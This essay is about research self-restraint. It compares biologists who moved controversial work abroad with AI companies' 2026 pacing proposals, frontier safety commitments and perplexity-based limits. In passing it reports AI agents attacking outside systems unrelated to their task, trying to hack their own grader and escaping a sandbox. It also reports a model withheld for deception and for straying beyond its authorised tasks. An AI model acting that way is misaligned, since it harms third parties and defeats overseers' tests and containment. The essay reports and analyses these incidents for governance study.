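Most criminal law applies only within a country's borders, as does the authority of inspectors and local biosafety committees, but a scientist's bad reputation carries across borders. Journals can refuse a paper wherever its author did the work, and a funder can cut off a grantee for work done overseas.

Two more terms adapt the compliance inequality to this choice. Let f be the share of the loss L that follows the researcher abroad, and K the cost of moving. If p, the chance of detection, stays the same, going abroad pays when

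B > f × p × L + K

Suppose B is 4, L is 10 and p is 0.9. A researcher who breaks the norm at home gains 4 but expects to lose 9, so she is better off obeying it. If half of the loss follows her abroad, she still expects to lose 4.5 and should stay at home. If only a fifth follows her, she expects to lose 1.8, and she is better off moving unless the burden of the move exceeds 2.2. Detection is probably less likely abroad, which makes moving more tempting.

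A professor who depends on grants and reputation has a high f. A company with private investors has a lower one.

### Early moves

Biologists who left strict places in the late 1970s mostly did not escape the rules. For instance, Thomas Maniatis left Harvard for a laboratory with tighter containment, and so did Walter Gilbert's group. Biogen's choice of Geneva looks more like an attempt to avoid strict rules. Xconomy links it to a fear among researchers and investors that differing local rules would cripple American biotechnology. But Biogen also had European founders, and it opened a laboratory in Cambridge within a few years, once the city had settled its rules, so uncertainty may have bothered companies more than strictness did.

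Martin Cline's case is closer to the definition. His team had put a gene into the bone marrow of irradiated mice, and he asked a committee at his university for permission to try the method on people. In July 1980, while the committee was still considering his request, he treated a patient in Jerusalem and another in Naples. Both had beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. *Gene therapy history* describes how he removed some of their bone marrow, added a gene and put the marrow back, without success. The committee rejected his request days after he treated the patients.

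Cline had a medical reason to go abroad, because the disease is common around the Mediterranean. Israel also had rules. The hospital in Jerusalem had agreed to a version of the experiment without recombinant DNA. Cline used recombinant DNA without telling the hospital, so he broke a condition in the host country as well as the rules at home.

The penalties that hurt Cline were American ones, the three years of NIH sanctions and the loss of his post as head of his division, which he gave up. His f was high because his career was in Los Angeles. No American team treated a patient with gene therapy again until 1990, when one did so with federal approval. Cline's punishment may have encouraged researchers to wait, but they also lacked a good way to get genes into enough cells.

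### An embryo sent to Mexico

Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. In mitochondrial replacement, a doctor moves the chromosomes from the mother's egg into a donor's egg whose own chromosomes have been removed. The child has the parents' chromosomes and mostly the donor's mitochondria, which only a daughter would pass on.

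John Zhang, who runs a fertility clinic in New York, used the method for a Jordanian couple whose two children had died of a mitochondrial disease. The congressional ban that keeps the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering trials of edited embryos also covered this treatment. Zhang's team transferred a male embryo in Mexico, and a boy was born in April 2016. Zhang told *New Scientist* that Mexico had "no rules". Two specialists in bioethics and law, César Palacios-González and María de Jesús Medina-Arellano, argued in 2017 that Mexican regulations allowed research on assisted fertilisation only to treat infertility, which was not the couple's problem. If they are right, Zhang benefited from weak enforcement rather than a missing rule.

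The FDA wrote to Zhang in August 2017 that his team had made the embryo in the United States and exported it to Mexico, so only the last step took place abroad. The FDA also told him to stop marketing the technique to Americans. But he kept his clinic, and a fertility journal published his account of the case. American authorities could more easily prevent a regular business at home than a single birth abroad.

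Britain legalised mitochondrial replacement in 2015 but requires a regulator to approve each patient's treatment. A country that permits a procedure can therefore supervise it more closely than one that has never considered it.

### Asking permission in Moscow

Denis Rebrikov planned to work in Russia rather than move abroad. He ran a genome-editing laboratory at a large state fertility centre in Moscow, and Russian law was unclear on whether he could implant an edited embryo. In June 2019 he proposed disabling CCR5, the gene He Jiankui had targeted, in embryos from women with HIV. He then turned to couples in which both partners were deaf because of the same faulty gene. The medical case for this was stronger than He Jiankui's, because every embryo such a couple produces inherits the fault, so screening cannot help them.

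Rebrikov said he would ask for official approval, but the health ministry ruled it out, and no birth followed. Russia had looked permissive mainly because nobody had forced its government to decide. The same may be true of other countries listed as having no ban, though Rebrikov made the Russian government's decision easy by announcing his plan first.

### The germline editing companies

American law allows most of the work that comes before an edited baby. According to Jewish World Review, the United States has no outright ban on privately funded editing of reproductive cells in the laboratory. A company can develop its method in California and, like Zhang, go abroad only for the last step.

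Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) and WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* describe four companies that made their plans public in 2025 or 2026:

| Company | Stated limit | Place | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap Bio | Serious disease first, though its website also advertised genes for height and intelligence | California, with trials planned in Honduras | Ran out of money and stopped work in late 2025 |
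| Manhattan Genomics | Disease prevention only | New York | Closed after about four months |
| Preventive | Hereditary disease only, and no baby until research shows the method is safe | San Francisco, with the United Arab Emirates reportedly under consideration | Still pursuing embryo editing in May 2026 |
| Origin Genomics | Research under independent ethics oversight | "Exclusively in the United States" | Launched in March 2026 and active that May |

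Preventive has the most money. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, said it had raised almost $30 million, according to KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*. Its backers include OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, his husband Oliver Mulherin, and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had privately spoken of a couple with a genetic disease who were interested in taking part. Journal reporter Katherine Long said in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that Harrington called this inaccurate. She had not been able to find out how the company would divide its work between the Emirates and the United States.

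Bootstrap Bio's plans were vaguer. Investors heard about plans for human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, while its co-founder Chase Denecke talked on a podcast about editing adults' genes in Próspera, a Honduran economic zone with loose rules on clinical studies. Honduras was also a risky choice because its Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that such zones were unconstitutional.

Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, told Connecticut Public (2025) that she wanted to work "in the light, with transparency". Her co-founder, Eriona Hysolli, blamed the company's break-up on a separate company of the same name in the Cayman Islands. Tie replied that Hysolli had known about it from the start. Tie returned the investors' money and founded Origin Genomics, which hopes to offer mitochondrial replacement if American law changes.

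Tie has also looked for a way around federal law inside the United States. Biopolitical Times' *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, a critical account, reports that she points to "Right to Try" laws in several states. Legislators wrote most of these laws to give dying patients access to experimental drugs, so they probably do not cover embryos.

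The founders blamed the two closures on money and a quarrel, so neither shows that the norm against edited pregnancies worked, though the norm may have made investors cautious. Piquard (2026), in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*, found that Preventive and Origin Genomics were still pursuing the idea in May, but neither is reported to have started a pregnancy.

Commercial pressure may make the stated limits hard to keep. Undark cites a 2019 estimate, based on 19 single-gene disorders, that embryo editing could help in fewer than a dozen American births a year where screening could not. Harrington has suggested that editing could one day cost $2,000 to $5,000 per cycle. Twelve cycles at $5,000 would bring in $60,000 a year, a tiny return on $30 million. A company could raise its price, but it would probably also want more customers. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist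 who advises Preventive, thinks it would be reasonable to extend a safe method to couples with only a few embryos to choose from. According to Long, Armstrong has gone further in private and talked of clinics that increase a child's bone density.

### How governments extend a norm abroad

A government can apply its criminal law to its citizens abroad. The American statute on biological weapons, for example, applies to American nationals anywhere in the world. Governments can also bind one another by treaty. About 30 countries have ratified the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, which forbids heritable changes to the human genome, but the United States, Britain, China and Russia have not. Export controls can stop materials, and occasionally manuscripts, from leaving the country.

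Funders can attach conditions to money they send overseas, but these conditions may achieve little, as the dispute over American-funded coronavirus research in Wuhan shows. From 2014, NIH supported EcoHealth Alliance, a New York charity that passed about $600,000 over several years to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had not promptly reported, as its grant required, that an altered bat virus made mice sicker than the original. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the result in 2018. Officials and critics also disagreed over whether the experiment counted as gain-of-function research, which depended on the definition they used.

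NIH asked for the institute's laboratory notebooks but did not get them. In 2023 the US government barred the institute from federal funding for ten years, but the institute had received none since 2020 and could continue with Chinese money. The US funding had been only about $120,000 a year, which never gave NIH much leverage over the institute.

In July 2026, the United States Government chose to withdraw from such places by prohibiting federal funding for any life sciences research in a "country of concern", however harmless the research. The policy also bars funding for work outside the United States by listed institutions or individuals. Officials were to draw up the list within 120 days and must review it every year. Computer-only research, which the policy does not otherwise restrict, also loses its funding if it involves anyone on the list.

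Elsewhere, if research could reasonably threaten health or security and the country's oversight does not meet American standards, an agency may fund it only after assessing the danger and the institution's own ability to supervise the work. A well-run laboratory in a poorly regulated country can therefore still qualify. The agency that wants to fund the research decides, with help from other agencies, whether the country's oversight is adequate, so it is partly judging its own project.

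The policy also makes it harder for American scientists to move forbidden work abroad secretly. Key members of a federally funded project must disclose research support from every non-federal source, including equipment and other in-kind support. A professor who ran an experiment in a foreign partner's laboratory would have to report that support or risk her grants by hiding it. This raises both p and f for scientists who still want federal money, but not for those who have given it up.

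A funder that stops paying for research in a country loses its right to reports from there. But NIH got one disputed report and no notebooks from Wuhan, so it may be giving up less information by withdrawing than the terms of its grants suggest.

### Whether one permissive country is enough

Some people argue that restraint is pointless if even one country allows the work. Such a country is likely to exist. If each of about 195 countries independently had a 99 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refused would be only 14 percent. But a researcher needs more than permission, and often has to get the rest from the country she left:

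- Money. Bootstrap Bio had picked a country but could not find enough investors.
- Skills and laboratories. Zhang's team made its embryo before sending it to Mexico.
- Tools. The Broad Institute told Undark that its written licences for CRISPR, including newer versions that avoid cutting both strands of DNA, prohibit germline use. However, a patent has force only in the countries that granted it.
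- Credit. He Jiankui broke the norm in China but wanted a leading Western journal to publish the result.
- Customers. A company needs prospective parents who can pay, and many of them live in countries that ban the procedure.
- A career to return to, which Cline damaged.

A rich company can buy much of this. No American law stops private investors from paying for embryo research, and scientists can travel. Preventive has money and experienced staff, so it is a harder test for the norm than Cline was. The home country could also do little after a birth, since it could hardly punish a child for having edited genes. Max Berry, a biotechnology entrepreneur, told a meeting in Berkeley in 2025 that a well-funded team could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Three professional and industry groups estimated that the safety research alone would take much more than a decade.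 These estimates could both be right if the team Berry described skipped most of that research.

One permissive country could allow a first birth without making the practice common. Travel, cost and doubts about safety would keep the numbers down, at least for a while. Pathogen research is more worrying because a virus that escapes in one country can spread to others.

Restraint in some countries reduces the risk of an accident even if others still allow the research. Suppose ten countries each have one laboratory with a 1 percent chance of a serious escape in a year. The chance of at least one escape is 9.6 percent. If nine of the laboratories stop, it falls to 1 percent. But if the nine move to the tenth country, the risk stays at 9.6 percent, or rises if safety standards there are worse.

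## How AI researchers have tried to restrain their own work

AI researchers began by following the biologists' example. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on risks from powerful technologies, brought them to Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. They adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 percent of participants. Under these principles, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and systems that improve themselves need strict controls. More than a thousand AI researchers signed. But the principles did not require anyone to postpone a particular experiment, and no funder turned them into rules as NIH had done for the biologists, so it is hard to say whether anybody has broken them.

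Two years later OpenAI, which went on to make ChatGPT, held back a finished model. It had trained GPT-2 to write fairly convincing text and feared that people would use it for spam and fake news. In February 2019 it released only a small version. It released larger ones over the next nine months and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students at Brown University had published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of computing, so OpenAI's decision had delayed public access to such a model by about six months.

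In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring authors to describe the possible harms of their work, and a year later it made the requirement part of a checklist. Authors did this after finishing the research, so the requirement, like a journal's refusal to publish, came too late to prevent the work.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no major developer announced a pause. In April, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company was not training GPT-5, so it could have met part of the letter's request without changing its plans. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, still thinks the idea made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that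 nobody could have used the extra months well, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later 20, promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The companies set the thresholds themselves. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies that had published a framework. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored how well 16 companies had kept similar, earlier promises to the White House. The average score was about half of the maximum, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The scores relied on what companies disclosed,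 so a company that protected its weights well without disclosing it would also have scored zero.

### Requests, proposals and acts in 2026

The argument changed in 2026 because AI systems were doing a growing share of AI research. Many researchers worried that each generation of models would help build the next one faster than people could learn to control it, a process called recursive self-improvement. They began to discuss pacing, which means slowing or staging AI development so that safeguards can keep up. Pacing would mainly constrain frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

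The year's initiatives differ a lot in what they commit anyone to. A request is for someone else to act, and a proposal sets out terms others could accept. A unilateral act changes what one company does, and the company can reverse it. In a binding agreement, several companies accept a limit and stand to lose something if they break it. No companies appear to have made such an agreement by early December.

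| Date in 2026 | Step | Kind | Who committed to something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* | Request to the US government | Nobody |
| September | Amodei's three-step plan | Proposal, with one unilateral commitment | Anthropic |
| September | OpenAI pauses training, then shelves a model | Unilateral acts | OpenAI |
| 29 September | White House accord | Voluntary agreement on controls, with no limit on speed | Six companies |
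| 22 November | Pachocki's common limits | Proposal | Nobody |
| 30 November | Altman and Brockman's essay | Proposal | Nobody |
| 30 November | Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait | Unilateral acts | Anthropic |
| 4 December | Kaplan's reply to Pachocki | Counter-proposal | Nobody |

### Why employees turned to government

Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the July statement opened with 1,134 signatures from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies. The count later reached 1,171. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that pacing would need, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

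Their reason, set out in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. This is the same problem as in the race between two laboratories. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote more bluntly in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

The biologists of 1974, by contrast, stopped first and got their rules later. It is a little strange for chief executives and chief scientists to ask a government to help restrain companies that they run. Employees also risked little by signing, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. But the statement was useful because, as Thinking Machines' chief scientist John Schulman pointed out, it made the worry common knowledge. A developer who knows that rivals would also like to slow down has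 less reason to assume that they will cheat. Schulman also wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

The next week, leading developers agreed to a more limited arrangement. They met officials at the White House and accepted a voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The text was not published, so outsiders could not tell what the companies had promised or whether they were keeping to it.

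### Amodei's plan and the White House accord

Amodei went further in September and wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face's, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

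The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

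Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators have since started work. The other two steps depend on people outside Anthropic. OpenAI took a similar position that month. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) offered to build industry standards with or without the government, including standards for when development should slow or stop, but added that the situation "demands more than voluntary commitments."

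The closest thing to an agreement was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed with President Trump on 29 September. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives information from all of them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

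Trump called the accord "morally binding", which is accurate because it created no legal requirement. As written, it improves on Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, whose members at first assessed their own progress. But a company could have all four layers in place and still train its next model as fast as it liked. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

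The third step has progressed less. The United States and China set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents in September, which Amodei welcomed. Within days, though, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

### A limit based on prediction

To agree on a limit, companies need something to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

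Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of text to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. To test it, the developer takes text that was not in the training data and records the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next. If those probabilities are a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₙ, then

loss = −(ln a₁ + ln a₂ + … + ln aₙ) / n

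perplexity = e^loss

(This loss is unrelated to L in the compliance inequality.) If a model gave three tokens in a row probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its loss would be 1.39 and its perplexity 4, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most other training methods make use of intelligence that comes from learning to predict. If so, better prediction is the trend to watch. The paper proposes that developers commit to limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on perplexity would be a minimum.

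The proposal had some urgency because Pachocki expected that AI might drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Monitoring may also be getting harder. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes an earlier essay in which Pachocki warned that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because models can now do more without writing out their reasoning.

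OpenAI also published its own scores going back to GPT-3.5, which gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. Biologists are wary of registries because they too can reveal progress to competitors.

Eight days later Altman and Brockman made the idea OpenAI's stated policy. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people) may become relative to humans. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. But they left out most of what would turn the proposal into an agreement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noticed that they did not say where the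 first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

### Kaplan's three objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, praised OpenAI for sharing data that companies usually keep secret, and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

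The most important is that loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results such as a solved problem or a program that runs. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives Kaplan's examples, with a capability index called AECI beside each loss:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
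| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 predicts text no better than GPT-4o, but it scores 15.5 points higher because reinforcement learning taught it to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 is the best predictor of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3. A rule against models with a prediction loss below 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

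OpenAI's own figures also suggest that a limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would hardly have slowed the progress that followed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although almost three years of rapid progress separate them. Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3, with a huge leap by GPT-6.2, so a limit might slow progress more now than it would have then.

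Kaplan also objects that companies could move the number without changing what a model can do, by altering how they organise the training or format the test. A simple example involves the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000 before dividing by the number of tokens. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 500 tokens and the other into 400, the losses are 2 and 2.5, and the perplexities about 7.4 and 12.2. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but it would not fix differences in the test text. Each company currently runs its own code on its own text, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights.

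The last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. That seems plausible, because rewarding a model for results encourages shortcuts that its developers did not intend. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, attacked their own grader.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a perplexity limit would slow AI progress, using open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit would at best roughly halve the speed of progress, so a year's worth of progress would take about 23 months. Ivanov doubts that the result would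 apply exactly to those companies, since they would put more effort into everything else if they could no longer improve pretraining.

Halving the speed would still be a large reduction. Kaplan's objections apply mainly to a limit based on perplexity alone, which is not quite what Pachocki proposed. The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Anthropic wants to combine measures of overall capability, of a model's ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the danger, but they are harder to define, and a company that wants to keep going will find more to argue about in three measures than in one number.

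Altman has suggested using the White House accord's promise of shared standards to agree on a common limit, but none appears to have come out of it yet. So far OpenAI and Anthropic have traded some secrets, which is at least a low-stakes test of whether one company will respond to the other's openness with its own. Anthropic did so within two weeks.

### What companies did alone

OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". At the end of September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive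 and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

By the test of Downs and colleagues, this is better evidence of restraint than any of the year's essays, because OpenAI had a nearly finished product and a planned release date. The evidence is still limited, because OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and it had a commercial reason not to sell an agent that exceeds its instructions. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited perhaps about a month longer than planned.

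On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones.

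Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, notes that the law Amodei wants would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The delay Anthropic has adopted alone is therefore less than a quarter of what it would like for everyone. This is roughly what the July signatories would predict, though it looks inconsistent, and the gap gives some idea of how long a company thinks it can hold back while its rivals are free to carry on. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading that day, which suggests that investors either expected the delay to cost little or valued the caution.

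Some critics think all this is far too little. Amodei regards a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group wants a pause as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. The two sides disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. Companies in democratic countries might manage a delay of a year or two among themselves, which Amodei hopes is enough, but if alignment takes ten years, delays of six weeks or 14 days will make almost no difference.

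### Leaving as a sanction

Quitting is the one penalty employees can impose without anyone's permission. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had also signed the 2023 letter, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A few people had already left, including David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. He had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken".

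Amodei describes a gentler version of the same pressure. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give the same reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He is not a neutral witness, but the mechanism makes sense wherever skilled researchers are scarce.

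When researchers leave, a company loses the people most likely to object. The economist Albert Hirschman argued more generally in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that an organisation may hear fewer complaints if its most critical members can easily go elsewhere. Suppose a company has 20 researchers who each have a 10 percent chance of speaking up about a dangerous training run. The chance that at least one does so is 88 percent. If 15 leave, it falls to 41 percent.

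Bengio's side could answer that those 15 people were also helping to build the models, and that a warning does little good if managers ignore it. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the company listens. A safety researcher whose tests can stop a release, as OpenAI's tests did in September, may do more good by staying than one who only writes reports.

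## Which of the conditions hold for AI research

The AI companies that held back in 2026 each did so alone and briefly. Whether they could keep a shared limit for longer depends partly on how many of the conditions that helped biologists also hold for AI developers. A condition is met if it gives AI developers about as much reason to keep a limit as it gave biologists in the cases where self-governance worked.

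### A few leaders and many followers

Over nine hours on 12 September 2026, the heads of four leading AI companies endorsed a slower pace. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m., Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) agreed an hour later, Altman followed at 12.30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m. (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Only a very small community could agree that quickly. If four companies each had an independent 0.99 chance of keeping a limit, all four would keep it with probability 0.96.

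AI companies can't see much of one another's work, though. A company may use a new model for its own research well before announcing it, so its rivals know it could break a limit but can't tell whether it has. In 1973, Berg likewise didn't know about an important experiment down the hallway.

There are also many followers, and the best open-weight models are only some months behind the leaders. A halt of a few weeks therefore needs to cover only the leaders, but a halt of two years would have to cover everyone who could catch up in that time. With 30 developers, the same calculation gives 0.74. Training a leading model takes so many advanced chips that the number of companies capable of it will probably stay small, but a follower only has to reach the point where the leaders stopped. The condition is partly met, mainly for short limits.

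### Sums already committed

AI developers are too late to make the kind of early agreement that gene drive researchers made. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic alone had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A company that has promised to pay for computers needs to earn money from them, so B, the benefit of breaking a limit, is already high.

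It may still be early enough for developers to agree not to build an AI system that designs its own successor without human help. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that no system had yet done this. Biologists similarly ruled out the mirror cell before anyone was trying to build one. But mirror cells were probably more than ten years away and had no customers, while AI companies have already made progress toward automated research and profit from each step. For AI development in general, the condition is not met.

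### Money, chips and credit

NIH could punish Martin Cline because he needed its grants. Frontier developers raise money from investors or, in Google's case, can draw on the profits of other businesses, so no public funder has similar leverage over them.

Computing suppliers are the most likely substitute for a funder like NIH. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC has a near monopoly on advanced chips, and that the Dutch company ASML dominates an essential kind of chip-making machine even more completely. If a supplier like these refused to serve a developer that broke a limit, the developer's loss would be enormous. But the supplier would lose a sale, whereas NIH lost no income when it withheld a grant. Suppliers would probably cut off a good customer only if a government made them, which would be regulation rather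 than self-governance, so the condition is not met.

Journals have even less influence, so this condition is not met either. Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, its account of AI's growing role in AI research, on its own website, and OpenAI published its perplexity scores itself, so no editor could have refused either. Individual researchers still want their peers' respect, which comes partly from papers. But a company gets most of its reward from customers, who don't care where it publishes.

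Developers keep many of their methods secret, as the biosecurity board asked the flu researchers to do in 2011. But they do it to protect themselves from competitors, and the secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether they are keeping a promise.

### A law that some companies want

The condition AI research meets best is the threat of legislation. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, describes three state laws. California's law requires developers to disclose how they manage safety, New York's follows the same approach, and Illinois's adds independent verification of key disclosures.

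Congress may go further. In September, legislators pressed the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Democrats won both houses in November and will take control in January 2027, although President Trump could veto their bills. Since August, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

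The threat of a law may also deter a single AI company more than it did a single biology laboratory. In the earlier example, a breach raised the chance of a law by 10 percentage points, which gave the offender an expected loss of 1. An accident at one of four or five famous companies could raise that chance much more. If it rose by 40 points, the company's expected loss would be 4, which would cancel the benefit of 4 in the running example.

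The threat of legislation can deter even a company that asks for a law, as OpenAI is doing, because the company may get a stricter or messier law than the one it would choose. Lehane wants a federal framework with independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. But he also warns against a "patchwork" of state laws, as biologists did in 1977 when they preferred one national rule to a different ordinance in every town. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may be the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The condition therefore counts as met, at least until Congress passes something or gives up.

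### Safety teams and shared standards

Members of a company's internal safety team, like those of an institutional biosafety committee, know the work they judge but are employed by the organization doing it. At Anthropic, Sam McCandlish, the officer responsible for the safety policy, is also a co-founder.

In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and agreed with its conclusion, but did not think the report adequately supported it (METR 2026). Part of the report's case rested on a survey of how staff used the company's models, which METR considered weak evidence for reasons including its size and wording. An internal team can reach the right conclusion for poor reasons, and a company that relies on that conclusion may not notice when it is no longer true.

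The best evidence in favour of internal review is that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its safety tests. But the companies have no equivalent of NIH, which could suspend funding when a committee failed. Illinois's audit requirement begins to fill that gap, so this condition is partly met.

AI also has no equivalent of the committee that turned Asilomar's statement into NIH's interim rules within a day. The White House accord partly meets the condition of having a norm-setter, because it commits six companies to meet regularly and set standards. But it gives no one the power to enforce those standards.

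### What METR could see at Anthropic

Outside evaluators have begun to make breaches easier to detect. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the most thorough attempt so far. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay them, but it let them use its models for free to analyze the data.

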